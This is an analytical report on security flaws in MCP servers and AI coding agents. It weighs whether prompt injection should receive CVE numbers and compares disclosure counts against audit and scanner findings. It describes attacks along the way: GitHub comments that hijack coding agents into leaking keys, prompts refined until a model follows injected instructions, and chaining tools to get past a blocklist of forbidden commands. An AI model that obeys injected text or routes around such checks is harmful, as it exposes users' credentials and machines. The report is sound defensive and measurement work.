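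All three companies paid Guan a bounty, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, according to VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*.

Anthropic's response was the least consistent. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical). It paid $100, blocked a command the attack had used, and added security advice to the documentation. But it said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

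A company can reasonably say that a tool is only safe with trusted input, but that doesn't explain why there was no advisory. People who had already set up the tool needed to know that strangers could steal their keys, and the CVE rules recommend assigning a number when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. Anthropic's own rating suggests that the harm could be serious.

Microsoft has the clearest public commitment on hosted services. In June 2024 it said it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. EchoLeak fits that policy. Amazon's two Strands records suggest that agent software with ordinary releases can get CVE numbers for injection flaws without much difficulty, at least when an approval step fails.

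### The case for numbering

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Zafran argues that without such identifiers, AI flaws take longer to fix after they are discovered. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks also says it wants AI flaws to be included in established systems such as the CVE Program.

CVE numbers also help people who never read security blogs, because scanners can alert them to software with CVE records. Some companies set deadlines for handling these alerts, but a flaw without a record may never enter that process. The maintainer may also feel less pressure to fix the flaw, because no public entry shows it as open.

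### The case against

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most developed argument against assigning CVEs to AI models. CVE records exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses. All models with unrestricted access are open to hostile prompts, so a record for one model would describe a weakness they all share and wouldn't help anyone fix it. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because a particular file is then compromised.

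This argument is persuasive for models, but it also supports assigning CVE numbers for many MCP attacks. NVIDIA compares prompt injection to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes on a hostile query, not in the database. MCP clients and servers are also applications, and they determine which text reaches the model, which tools it can use and when the user has to give approval.

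StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, objects to using CVEs to track flaws in AI models at all. In *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, it argues that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI systems don't behave the same way every time. The second point is weak because race conditions, in which a program fails only when events happen in a certain order, are also unpredictable and have long had CVE numbers. For prompt injection, MITRE simply advises repeating each test several times.

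The concern about noise is harder to answer. The rules explicitly allow a number for a vulnerability without a fix, and they also cover products that no longer get fixes. But a record for the GitHub demonstration would list every version of the server as affected and none as fixed. A scanner would warn about every installation indefinitely, and administrators would probably learn to ignore the warnings. If CNAs issued similar records for every server that can read both private data and strangers' text, the warnings would cover a large part of the MCP ecosystem.

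CVE numbers therefore make the most sense when a specific control is missing or doesn't work, as in Cursor, Strands and the hidden text in Claude Code. For attacks that combine legitimate tools, a single record for the general problem would be more useful than hundreds for individual servers. CNAs could use that record to explain which combinations are dangerous and how to restrict them.

### How large the gap is

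*mcp-security-workshop* describes 54 attacks, flaws and design problems, not counting its list of reference works. Only 19 of them (35%) have a CVE number. None of the 15 entries in its section on attacks through the model's context has one.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because some entries describe a general technique or a survey and not a flaw in one product. Here are the same 54 entries, sorted by what they concern:

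| What the entry concerns | Entries | With a CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| A code or access flaw in named software | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| Prompt injection against a named product | 7 | 0 |
| A technique for attacking models or their users across products | 9 | 0 |
| Protocol design, registries, malicious packages, surveys and one repeat | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 19 (35%) |

The WhatsApp demonstration counts as a technique because a malicious server could target other servers in the same way. Even excluding techniques, the contrast is large, at 70% for conventional flaws and zero for prompt injection.

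The prompt injection section has no CVE numbers partly because of how the catalogue sorts its entries. The Git server attack can start with injected text, but the catalogue lists it under command injection because of the code flaws. Prompt injection attacks that get CVE numbers usually involve such a flaw, so they tend to be listed in other sections. The catalogue also leaves out CurXecute, which would have been an exception.

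Zealynx lists CVE numbers for a much higher share of its incidents, 11 of 16 (69%) from April 2025 to April 2026. The two prompt injection cases without numbers are again GitHub and WhatsApp. However, a single Zealynx entry can cover several CVE numbers, and the one for OX Security's disclosure lists nine. The whole table has 22, although the summary says "at least 14".

The difference between 35% and 69% comes mainly from what each compiler chose to include. Zealynx says it excludes demonstrations that had no effect on real users, while *mcp-security-workshop* includes any attack with a working demonstration. Zealynx also took four of its five incidents without CVE numbers from a single blog post, *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025). Nine incidents appear in both catalogues. Together, the catalogues list 61 separate incidents, of which 24 (39%)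 have a CVE number.

Neither share is an estimate for MCP flaws in general, because nobody has a list of all the unnumbered ones. But the entries give a rough idea of how much the CVE tallies leave out. The 16 prompt injection attacks and techniques in *mcp-security-workshop* all date from 2025, a year with close to 100 MCP-related CVE records. Adding all 16 would raise the total by about 16%, and adding only the attacks on named products would raise it by 7%. Those increases are modest, but prompt injection, which barely appears in the classifications, would then make up between 7% and 14% of the cases. These figures are minimums, since the catalogue is surely incomplete.

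### Advisories without a number

Advisories without a CVE number seem to explain little of the gap, since every advisory that Shi and colleagues found described a flaw already in NVD. No one seems to have counted unnumbered advisories across all MCP projects, and they may be more common in obscure projects.

A few disclosed flaws appear to lack CVE numbers. *mcp-security-workshop* gives only a GitHub advisory number for a DNS rebinding flaw in a server for the Neo4j database, though it may have omitted a CVE number. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Profullstack/Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a command injection flaw, scored 9.8, in a server that accepted network requests without a login. This flaw also appears to have no CVE number. A number can also arrive after the advisory, as it did for Laravel's two advisories in September 2026.

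When a project updates a library to remove a flaw, the CVE rules forbid a new number for the update and recommend that the advisory cite the library's existing one. One example is the mcp-handler advisory about the TypeScript SDK's data leak.

### Other registers

The Vulnerable MCP Project comes closest to covering the flaws that a CVE search would miss, because its list includes flaws without CVE numbers. *mcp-security-workshop* links to the project for most of its own entries, including the GitHub attack.

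Most other efforts catalogue types of risk. The security non-profit OWASP publishes top-ten lists for language models and MCP, and MITRE's ATLAS describes attackers' techniques. These help developers decide what to defend against, but an administrator can't use them to determine whether a particular version of a server is safe.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group with an AI safety arm, has become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and could in principle assign CVE numbers to more AI flaws. TechInformed reports that its scope currently covers only its own software tools. For a flaw in an open-source MCP server, a GitHub advisory is probably the best substitute for a CVE record. Once GitHub has reviewed the advisory, scanners that use OSV can find it without a CVE number.

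## Disclosed flaws compared with flaws found by audits

The public record probably contains about a tenth of the exploitable flaws in open-source MCP servers. That estimate relies mainly on one sweep of 19,000 code repositories by TrendAI and depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. Researchers who searched MCP servers directly found from 0.3 to 124 confirmed flaws per 100 servers or repositories.

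Audits also find a different mix of flaws. SQL injection was the most common type that TrendAI confirmed by hand, but it makes up 4% or less of the disclosed flaws that researchers have classified.

### TrendAI's sweep, stage by stage

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe using AI agents to read the code and then checking some of the results themselves.

| Stage | Who decided | Findings left |
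|---|---|---|
| First search | An agent running on Google's Gemini | 17,558 |
| Removal of obvious errors | A second agent on the same model | Just over 15,000 |
| Random sample | Chance | 2,287 |
| Stricter check | An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 438 |
| Manual review | The researchers | 93 |

The researchers confirmed about 4% of the sampled findings. Even among the 438 that passed the stricter check, only 21% were exploitable. In 56%, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported an SQL injection that let an attacker write to a database, although the server already allowed users to do that. Another 17% concerned missing authentication, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore. The remaining 5% were real but very unlikely to be exploited.

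SQL injection accounted for 26% of the 93 confirmed flaws, remote code execution for 22.5%, path traversal for 19%, and authentication bypass for 7.5%. SQL injection led remote code execution by only about three flaws.

Oliveira and Fiser also looked for signs of AI-written code, such as emojis and large numbers of error-handling blocks. They found these signs in 43% of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws, and they estimate that at least 20% of all the repositories contain AI-written code. But larger programs are more likely to show these signs and have more code that could contain flaws. Recorded activity by AI bots was less common in the flawed repositories (3%) than in all repositories (8.3%). The sweep therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is less secure.

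### Testing the estimate of 600 to 1,650

TrendAI estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable flaws, with a best guess of about 770. The calculation multiplies a rate per finding by a number of repositories, which would be correct only if each repository had exactly one finding.

```
confirmed rate      = 93 ÷ 2,287                     = 4.07% of findings
TrendAI's estimate  = 4.07% × 19,000 repositories    = about 770
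corrected estimate  = 4.07% × 15,000 findings        = about 610 flaws
```

Scaling TrendAI's whole range in the same way gives about 470 to 1,300 flaws.

The number of affected repositories is lower still. The sample covered about 15% of the findings, so a repository with one real flaw had a 15% chance of appearing among the 68, and one with several flaws had a higher chance. That implies at most about 450 affected repositories (68 ÷ 0.152), or 2.3% of the total, before allowing for flaws the agents missed. TrendAI's published range is 3.1% to 8.6%.

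Missed flaws are the largest uncertainty. The Claude agent rejected 1,849 of the sampled findings, and nobody checked those by hand. For the top of its range, TrendAI assumes that the agent missed up to 40% of the real flaws. This is less cautious than it sounds, because it means that only about 3% of the rejected findings were real. If 5% were real, the estimate would double. The first agent may also have failed to flag some flaws.

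The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. About 17% of the findings that the researchers dismissed for lack of context involved remote code execution, and Oliveira and Fiser say some in this group may still be exploitable. An attacker who controlled the model's replies could use such a flaw to reach the user's machine. Counting the whole group would raise the estimate from 610 to about 890.

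### Audits that tried the attacks

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test by requiring a working attack for each flaw. Its tool traces untrusted input through a server's code to a dangerous operation. It then generates a prompt, checks how a model responds, and revises the prompt until the attack works or the tool stops trying. It found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories. One was in bytebot, a popular program that lets a model operate a computer. An attacker could hide a command in a file path and gain full control of the container in which the program runs.

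That is 0.27 flaws per 100 repositories, about a twelfth of the rate in TrendAI's sweep. The 106 flaws are a minimum, because Sun and colleagues looked only for command injection, path traversal and request forgery, and they excluded tools meant to perform privileged operations. Their method also works only if the server runs and the model follows instructions.

By May 2026, 67 of the 106 flaws had CVE numbers. That total, from a single research team, equals 71% of the 95 records that Girnus and colleagues counted for all of 2025. Most of the 106 got numbers once researchers had a working attack, which suggests that most flaws stay out of the record because nobody has looked for them or reported them.

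At the other extreme, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, confirmed 124 flaws in a sample of 100 servers. Their tool, SCAN-MCP, produced 150 reports for those servers, and the researchers reproduced the attacks by hand in an isolated environment. The count is high partly because they include servers whose tools are supposed to run commands, if the tools don't restrict those commands. Sun and colleagues would exclude many of these.

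SCAN-MCP also searches for flaws that appear only when tools on the same server are combined. One server had a tool that ran commands but blocked dangerous ones such as "rm", which deletes files, and a second tool that wrote files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a script containing "rm" and then run it with the first. The researchers confirmed 19 such combinations. When they tried the last tool in each sequence on its own, none of the attacks worked.

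Flaws like this may not get CVE numbers even if someone reports them, because a list of forbidden commands is arguably an "inherently imperfect" defence under the CVE rules. In another case, Zha and colleagues reported that an attacker could make a widely used browser server upload private files to the attacker's site. The vendor first called this out of scope, then fixed it about two weeks later.

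Even SCAN-MCP missed 43 of the 70 confirmed flaws in single tools that Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard found on the same servers. SCAN-MCP found 105 such flaws, including the other 27. If the two sets of findings were independent, the overlap would imply about 270 such flaws in total (105 × 70 ÷ 27). They probably weren't independent, so this is only a rough indication.

### Tests of servers on the internet

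The audits above examined code, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested running servers. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and audited 414 of them with a tool that sent test inputs.

Padilla verified 68 flaws and filed them as GitHub advisories, or 16 per 100 audited servers. Only 19 were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were under a 90-day embargo. Many of those embargoes have probably ended since.

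One public advisory covers an SQL injection in a server for searching documents. Padilla sent a condition that is always true and got a much larger response than usual, which indicated that the server had run the condition as part of the query. Another advisory covers request forgery in a document server. A request for the address of Amazon's cloud credentials service took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could obtain the credentials, because that service normally answers almost immediately.

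In the paper, 91.8% of the audited servers had no OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses. Some of them used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all were open. The figure excludes stdio servers, which Padilla could not reach from the internet.

### Static analysis and the registry census

The highest figures come from programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) analysed 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars on GitHub. It found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%) and 15,962 weaknesses in total, an average of 72 per server.

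More than half of these findings concern missing or faulty authentication or authorization, but a missing login often isn't a flaw in a stdio server. The researchers also used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries. They report refining the queries until they ran without errors and behaved consistently, but a query that does both can still flag safe code.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often such findings are wrong. Kraishan collected all 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry in August 2026, obtained code for 14,353 servers, and searched it for 31 patterns. To correct the totals, Kraishan labelled 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven types, and used the share that were real.

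| Type | Findings that were real | Servers flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked web requests | 71% | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Forwarding a caller's login token | 79% | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 24% | 0.88% | 0.21% |
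| Command injection | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |

After this correction, the share of servers with a high-severity problem falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The figure for command injection falls the most because a pattern can find a call to the shell but often can't show whether an attacker controls the text passed to it. The scanner found no overt tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, although it would miss disguised instructions.

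The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add flaws the scanner missed. Kraishan considers the miss rate small, because only 2 of 120 files without findings turned out to have a problem. However, the scanner found nothing in roughly 245,000 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of those files contain a problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings the scanner produced, including false alarms. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, the actual number could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,500. The true rates may therefore be well above the corrected ones.

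### Why scanner totals can't stand in for disclosures

A disclosed flaw usually comes with a named product, affected versions, and confirmation that someone has checked it, while a scanner alert may have none of these and is often wrong.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested this on the largest scale in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They used AI agents to turn code from public repositories into working servers, repairing installation problems along the way. Their collection has 64,611 different servers, more than 37,288 of which can be tested while running. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. The scanners' results also conflicted with one another.

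This doesn't prove that fewer than half of the servers have a problem, because a server is risky if even one of its alerts is correct. If a server had five independent alerts, each with a 40% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 92%. But a label that applies to nearly every server doesn't help anyone choose between them, and the number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of flaws.

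Zha and colleagues compared several tools on their 100 servers:

| Tool | Reports | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which matches code patterns | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The researchers built SCAN-MCP, the tool that performed best, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to it. The filters that raise its share of real reports also remove some genuine flaws. Without them, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real, and the filters removed 44 of those 168.

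Scanners can miss deliberate attacks too. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers created for the purpose. One of them, mcp-scan, detected only four servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions.

Some published totals don't show how little checking was behind them. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, a follow-up to the sweep, reports "confirmed security issues" in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23%. That is far above the company's earlier estimate of 3.1% to 8.6%. The new figure probably comes from automated findings, since Oliveira and Fiser checked only 438 by hand. It also includes problems that TrendAI classes as "vulnerable by design".

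Even an accurate scan can soon be out of date. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Kraishan found 370 servers in the registry that had kept their name but moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an earlier audit may not apply to what runs at the new address.

### What share of flaws becomes public

The four audits that confirmed individual flaws give very different rates:

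| Audit | What counted | Flaws per 100 servers or repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Three types, with a working attack through a model | 0.3 |
| Oliveira and Fiser, recalculated | Flaws judged exploitable by hand, extrapolated from a sample | 3.2 |
| Padilla | Verified flaws in internet-facing servers | 16 |
| Zha and colleagues | Reproduced attacks, including on tools meant to run commands | 124 |

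TrendAI's sweep is probably the best basis for comparison with CVE records. It covers many types of flaw but excludes missing authentication and actions that the server already permits. Maintainers have usually fixed disclosed flaws, so few of the 95 records from 2025 should overlap with the flaws still in the code. Disclosed flaws would make up 13% of the total, or 95 ÷ (95 + 610), if there were 610 undisclosed flaws, and 7% if there were 1,300.

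This estimate is rough because some of the 95 records may concern clients, and the two counts don't cover exactly the same period or set of programs. Under Zha and colleagues' broader definition, the 10,121 servers in their collection would have about 12,500 flaws, and less than 1% of them would be publicly disclosed. They warn that their sample contains few large servers, so this second estimate is even less certain.

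Flaws missing from the CVE record occur in popular projects as well as obscure ones. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings, and TrendAI found that popular and unpopular servers had similar numbers of issues. Both results rely on automated findings. If they are right, the CVE record overstates the share of flaws in well-known software, because researchers look there more often.

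### Why the types differ

Path traversal makes up almost the same share of disclosed flaws as of the flaws TrendAI confirmed by hand, but the shares of SQL injection and command execution differ greatly between the two groups.

| Type | Disclosed flaws, Shi and colleagues | TrendAI, confirmed by hand | TrendAI's follow-up, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands or code | 55% | 22.5% | 18% |
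| Path traversal or file access | 17% | 19% | 33% |
| SQL injection | 4% | 26% | 8% |

The last column includes only the 2,642 issues that TrendAI classes as vulnerabilities. SQL injection's share is much lower there, which suggests that it may not rank first in a larger sample, as it does in the manual review. The 93 confirmed flaws come from 68 repositories, so a few database servers that repeat the same mistake in many queries could greatly raise SQL injection's share. In the follow-up, TrendAI describes one company with seven affected database connectors, several of which had SQL injection flaws. Reviewers may also confirm reports of SQL injection more often than reports of other types, because they can easily see when code inserts text into a query.

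Still, 26% and 4% are far enough apart that the record probably underrepresents SQL injection. A shortage of database tools can't explain the gap, because Shi and colleagues found that 7.1% of the tools in their 100 popular servers accessed databases, compared with 5.0% that ran terminal commands. Kumar and colleagues' scan also flagged about 1,070 possible SQL injections in popular Python servers, though many may be false alarms.

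Unresponsive maintainers explain the small number of disclosed flaws better than they explain why the mix of types differs from what audits find. Padilla found that some developers fixed flaws within a day, while others didn't reply for weeks or had abandoned their projects. Slow replies and abandonment would reduce disclosures of all types about equally, unless developers abandon database servers more often than other servers.

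A better explanation is that researchers look for some flaws more than others. Command injection attracts them because it usually gives an attacker control of the machine. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Kraishan searched for SQL injection. Both studies are too recent to have shaped the existing classifications, but the CVEs from Sun and colleagues' audit will make the record underrepresent SQL injection even more.

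Maintainers may also be less willing to treat SQL injection as a vulnerability, because many database servers already let the model write its own queries and an injected query may give an attacker nothing new. That reasoning fails when the server is supposed to limit access, as the official Postgres server was. The six CVE records for the project's reference servers all seem to concern the filesystem and Git servers, so the tallies apparently omit the SQL injection flaws in the official Postgres and SQLite servers.
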